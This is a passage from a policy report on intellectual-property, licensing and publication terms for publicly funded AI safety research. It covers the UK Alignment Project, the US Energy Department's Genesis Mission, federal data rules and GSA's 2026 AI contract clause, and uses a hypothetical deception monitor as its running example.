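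Methods that need slow or expensive human work are harder to rediscover. If a training procedure's benefits appear only after months of use by real customers, an agent trying to rediscover it has little to measure until then. Some secrets can keep their value when rivals are just as capable. If a laboratory tests its models with 500 hidden questions, another laboratory can write its own 500, perhaps better ones, without learning which questions are in the first set. The hidden questions remain useful until someone leaks them or they become too easy for the models.

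## Can the funding contract settle ownership and access in advance?

If a funder and a university agree before the research starts on who may use the results, they can prevent some of the delay that exclusive rights cause. Agreeing is easier then because no company has yet offered money for the technique. But the funder has to write terms for results it can't foresee, and a grant agreement binds only the people who sign it.

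### The UK Alignment Project's grant terms

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs the Alignment Project, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Under paragraph 17 of DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement*, the recipient owns everything it produces during the funding period, including inventions, software, databases and know-how. Each side keeps what it owned before.

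The ministry receives a free, irrevocable, worldwide license to all of this material and can sublicense it. This is much broader than the US government's license under the Bayh-Dole Act, which covers only use by or for the United States. The British ministry can publish the material, let any person use it and sell products that contain it, but only "for the purpose of supporting other projects". The agreement doesn't define "other projects", which might mean only other research projects or might include a developer's work on a commercial model.

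If a British university had invented the deception monitor, the ministry could perhaps sublicense it to every developer without a proceeding like march-in. An AI company that paid the university for an exclusive license therefore could not be sure of keeping its rivals out. But the ministry's license does not cover patents the company already owned, and it does not require the team to hand over its labeled recordings unless the project plan lists them as a deliverable.

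A university doesn't seem to need the ministry's consent to publish its own results. Paragraph 12 forbids the recipient to disclose confidential information only if it is information "belonging to the Authority", meaning the ministry, and under paragraph 17 the results belong to the recipient. This limit matters because the definition of confidential information includes "any information developed by the Parties in the course of delivering the Funded Activities", which seems to cover every result. Paragraph 22, on publicity, requires the team to acknowledge the funding but not to ask for approval. The grant can also pay for publication.

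The university might need consent to publish a result that government staff helped to produce. AISI assigns each project a research sponsor, who typically speaks to the team every month. If the sponsor had suggested how to train the classifier, the ministry could argue that it owned this information. The university could avoid the problem by asking at the start for written confirmation that it may publish everything the project produces.

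The agreement also makes it a fundamental condition that the funded activities are not economic activities, which is meant to keep the grant from becoming an unlawful subsidy. A team that sold monitoring to banks as part of the funded project would break this condition, but it doesn't seem to stop the university from licensing the monitor afterwards. A separate term could complicate a sale. The recipient needs the ministry's consent to dispose of an asset it acquired or improved with the grant, and the definition of an asset is broad enough that it might include a patent.

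### What other applicants to the Alignment Project may sign

These terms apply only to grants the ministry pays for. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the Canadian AI Safety Institute among the program's other backers, and each may use its own agreement. For-profit applicants face additional terms set by the funders.

AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) told applicants that recipients own their intellectual property and that funding agreements are typically not negotiable. It said that funders would probably decide on publication and commercial use case by case, and that applicants should check with their funder before releasing results. A university that read only these answers might think it needed permission that the ministry's own agreement doesn't require.

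The answers also describe the license differently from the sample agreement. The sample agreement grants it to the ministry alone, while the answers describe it as going to "the Alignment Project" and don't mention supporting other projects. If an agreement with another funder used the answers' broader wording, it would be unclear whether Anthropic and Amazon also received rights. A rival developer would want to know this before helping with the research.

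Companies may receive venture capital instead of a grant, in exchange for a share of the business. AISI warned that projects with such backing may have further considerations about commercial or sensitive information. An investor has good reason to want a monitor kept secret or licensed exclusively, and the published documents contain no provision for a public license. Two teams in the same program could therefore invent similar monitors, and the government could share one with anyone while only paying customers could use the other.

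### The Genesis Mission

The US Energy Department has published more detailed terms for the Genesis Mission, a program that uses AI to speed up scientific research. Genesis is not a safety program, but the templates include an optional request for models that demonstrate interpretability, control and robustness against attack. President Trump's November 2025 order creating the program called for clear policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets in the work it produces.

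The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) fall outside the Bayh-Dole Act, but the department wrote most of the Act's terms into them. Each award includes one of two patent appendices, either the standard Bayh-Dole clause with some changes or a simplified version. Under both, the awardee can keep title to its inventions, the government gets a free license for its own use, and the department has march-in rights.

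The simplified version expressly extends the government's license to the "American science cloud", a computing platform for researchers, and to developing and sharing AI models for science. It also leaves out the requirement that employees promise in writing to assign their inventions to the awardee. After *Stanford v. Roche*, a university that signs this version should make sure its employment forms contain that assignment.

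Both versions require awardees to manufacture products based on their inventions substantially in the United States unless the department agrees that this is not commercially feasible. If an awardee breaks this term, the department can demand title to every invention made under the agreement without paying. This penalty is severe, given that it is unclear what counts as manufacturing software.

Many projects will include one of the department's national laboratories. The awardee's agreement covers the awardee's inventions, and the laboratory's own contract with the department covers the laboratory's. The laboratory offers the awardee an option to negotiate an exclusive license to the laboratory's inventions in an agreed field. Each side has 30 days to comment on the other's papers, but the publishing side only has to consider the objections.

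### How the Genesis terms treat data and models

The department's templates also define "AI artifacts", which include code, datasets, model weights, prompts and test suites. A party owns the artifacts it develops alone, and the parties jointly own those they develop together. For a model that someone fine-tunes during the project, meaning an existing model given further training, the templates offer three choices:

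- The party that did the training owns the weights.
- The parties own the weights jointly.
- The laboratory owns the architecture and training code, and the awardee owns the weights for the particular task.

Suppose a university and a laboratory fine-tune a model to be more honest. Under the last option, the university would own weights that are useful mainly with that model, while the laboratory would own the code that other developers need to train their own models. A university that wants the method to spread should ask for ownership of the code or insist that the laboratory release it.

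The awardee and the department also choose between open and proprietary data terms. Under the open terms, the government can publish all the data it receives and let anyone use it. These terms don't license the university's patent on what the code does, so a funder that wants open access has to cover both the data and the patent.

Under the proprietary terms, the awardee can mark its data and models as protected for a period the department sets. The template for projects with a laboratory uses five years, which may be far longer than a monitor stays useful.

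The proprietary terms also limit foreign access. For two years after the project ends, the awardee needs the department's approval to license the results to entities under foreign ownership or control, and for countries such as China and Russia the approval requirement has no time limit. But the awardee may offer its inventions to the general public under a free, nonexclusive license. During those two years, it could therefore release the monitor to everyone for free, but would need approval to license it privately to a British company. This is sensible for a safety technique because it discourages private deals more than open release. In a project with a laboratory, however, both parties must agree to an open-source release and first check it for protected data and dangerous capabilities.

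### Code, data and weights under ordinary US awards

A patent on the monitor would not cover the code and data from an ordinary federal grant. These fall under a separate rule, section 200.315 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The university may hold copyright in code it writes on the grant, but the agency can use that code and authorize others to use it "for Federal purposes". The agency has similar rights to the data.

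It is unclear whether helping a private company make its own model safer is a federal purpose. An agency whose mission includes AI safety could reasonably argue that it is, but a cautious developer might not rely on that argument. The rule also doesn't mention model weights. Weights may count as data, which would let the agency obtain them. Copyright probably doesn't protect them, so the university controls them mainly by keeping them secret. If the team deletes the recordings or never documents the threshold, the agency's rights are of little use. The grant should therefore list exactly what the team must deliver and when.

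Research contracts usually give the government more rights. The standard clause for civilian agencies has long given it unlimited rights in most data first produced under the contract. If the agency lets the contractor claim copyright in software, however, the government normally loses the right to distribute copies to the public. Under defense contracts, the government's rights depend more on who paid for the work. When both sides pay, the government can normally use the data for its own purposes for five years and for any purpose after that. Since February 2026, defense contracting officers have used revised general rules on patents, data and copyrights under DoD's *Class Deviation*, so a contractor should check the current wording.

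An agency can ask for more than these defaults. In 2017 the Education Department adopted a rule requiring many of its grantees to release copyrighted materials under open licenses. An agency could require an open license for the monitor's code without an exceptional-circumstances finding, because the Bayh-Dole Act covers inventions rather than copyright.

### The 2026 fight over federal AI contracts

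Companies objected strongly when the government tried to claim ownership of customized AI systems. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing contracts for many federal agencies, proposed the terms in March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government ownership of all "custom developments". The law firm Jenner & Block pointed out that these included models fine-tuned under the contract, so the supplier would keep only its base model.

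The draft also let the government use an AI system for any lawful purpose. Another law firm, Gibson Dunn (2026), warned that this could conflict with a model's safety controls, although the draft did not require suppliers to retrain a model or change its weights.

GSA revised the terms in June. Suppliers would keep their base models and their "background data", such as reference materials they already owned, and the government would get a narrower license than before, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. But the government would still own custom developments, according to PubKGroup's summary. In July, the software trade group BSA asked GSA to change how the terms divide ownership and licenses. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had other major complaints, including that the terms might exclude open-source AI (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause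 hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

The final version took effect on October 19 as a temporary departure from GSA's regulations, and formal rulemaking will follow. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause applies only when the government is buying AI, and normally not when a contractor uses AI internally. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that background data now includes intellectual property developed independently of the contract. That should protect a monitor that a university invented on an earlier grant. The government may still own a version that a startup adapts for one agency, since Will describes no change to the June draft on that point.

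None of this applies to research grants, but the final terms could affect how suppliers use safety techniques. Suppliers have to tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, which might include switching off a deception monitor.

### Terms for the deception monitor

A US agency that wanted the monitor to spread quickly could offer the university and its partner company these terms:

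1. The university owns its inventions, code and data.
2. If the university patents the monitor, any developer may run it free of charge on models that the developer builds.
3. The university may give a startup an exclusive license to sell monitoring to other organizations. The exclusivity ends if the startup stops developing its product.
4. When the paper appears, or at the end of the grant if that is sooner, the university releases the code, the labeled recordings, the threshold and the trained classifier for anyone to use. The team may hold back successful attacks on real models but must share them with the developers of those models.
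5. Neither the agency nor the company can veto a paper. The company has 30 days to read a draft and ask the team to remove the company's own confidential information.
6. The company promises not to enforce its own patents against anyone for running the monitor.

The agency could add a share-alike term for patented improvements, but some developers would then avoid the monitor, and most of the benefit already comes from the free license and the release of the materials.

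### What the terms would cost

Nobody appears to have measured how many applicants such terms deter. The Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications in its first round despite its terms, which is weak evidence that most universities will accept a funder's claim to use their results. Many of the researchers probably never read the terms and had few other places to apply.

The free license would prevent the university from selling exclusivity to the AI company. Few universities would turn down a $1.5 million grant for that reason, since licensing rarely covers its costs. Some startups would lose interest, because the leading AI developers could use the method without paying them. A startup that planned to sell to hospitals and banks would still have most of its market.

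The company gives up the most. If it was paying a fifth of a $1.5 million project and withdrew, the agency could cover the missing $300,000, but access to the company's unreleased models would be much harder to replace. The company might also refuse to let the team release recordings of those models' activations, because they could reveal how the models work. The team could instead repeat the experiment on a freely available model and release the recordings from that, which would take some extra computing and perhaps a few weeks' work.

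If the company still objected, the agency should give up the patent promise before giving up the release of the code and recordings. The company might struggle to enforce a patent on reading activations, but without the code and recordings, every other developer could lose months.

### What US law lets an agency require

The agency's legal power depends on the type of agreement. The table covers unclassified research funded by an agency that Congress has authorized to use other transactions.

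| Term | Ordinary grant to a university | Other transaction |
|---|---|---|
| University owns the results | Already the default | Open to negotiation |
| Free patent license for developers | Requires an exceptional-circumstances finding, unless the university volunteers | Agency can make it a condition |
| Exclusive license for a startup | Already allowed, with a preference for US manufacturing | Open to negotiation |
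| Release of code, data and weights | Agency can generally require it | Agency can make it a condition |
| No veto on papers | Federal policy already bars the agency from restricting them; the agency can also require that the university refuse a company veto | Agency can make it a condition |
| Company's patent promise | Agency can ask for it, but the company has to agree | Binding if the company signs |

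No grant term can rule out a secrecy order if the university files for a patent.

An agency that wants to avoid a formal finding can ask applicants how they plan to license their inventions. Since 1999, NIH has urged its grantees to share research tools widely and avoid unnecessary exclusive licenses. This works best as encouragement. If only applicants who offered free patent licenses won grants, a rejected university could argue that the agency had imposed the license without making the finding the Act requires.

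Other transactions avoid that problem, and the Energy Department, the Defense Department and NSF can all use them, but negotiation takes time. The Energy Department gives Genesis teams 90 days after an award to sign the agreements among themselves, which would be a quarter of a 12-month safety project. An agency could save most of that time by publishing standard terms with the call for proposals and changing them only when a project has an unusual need, such as access to an unreleased model.
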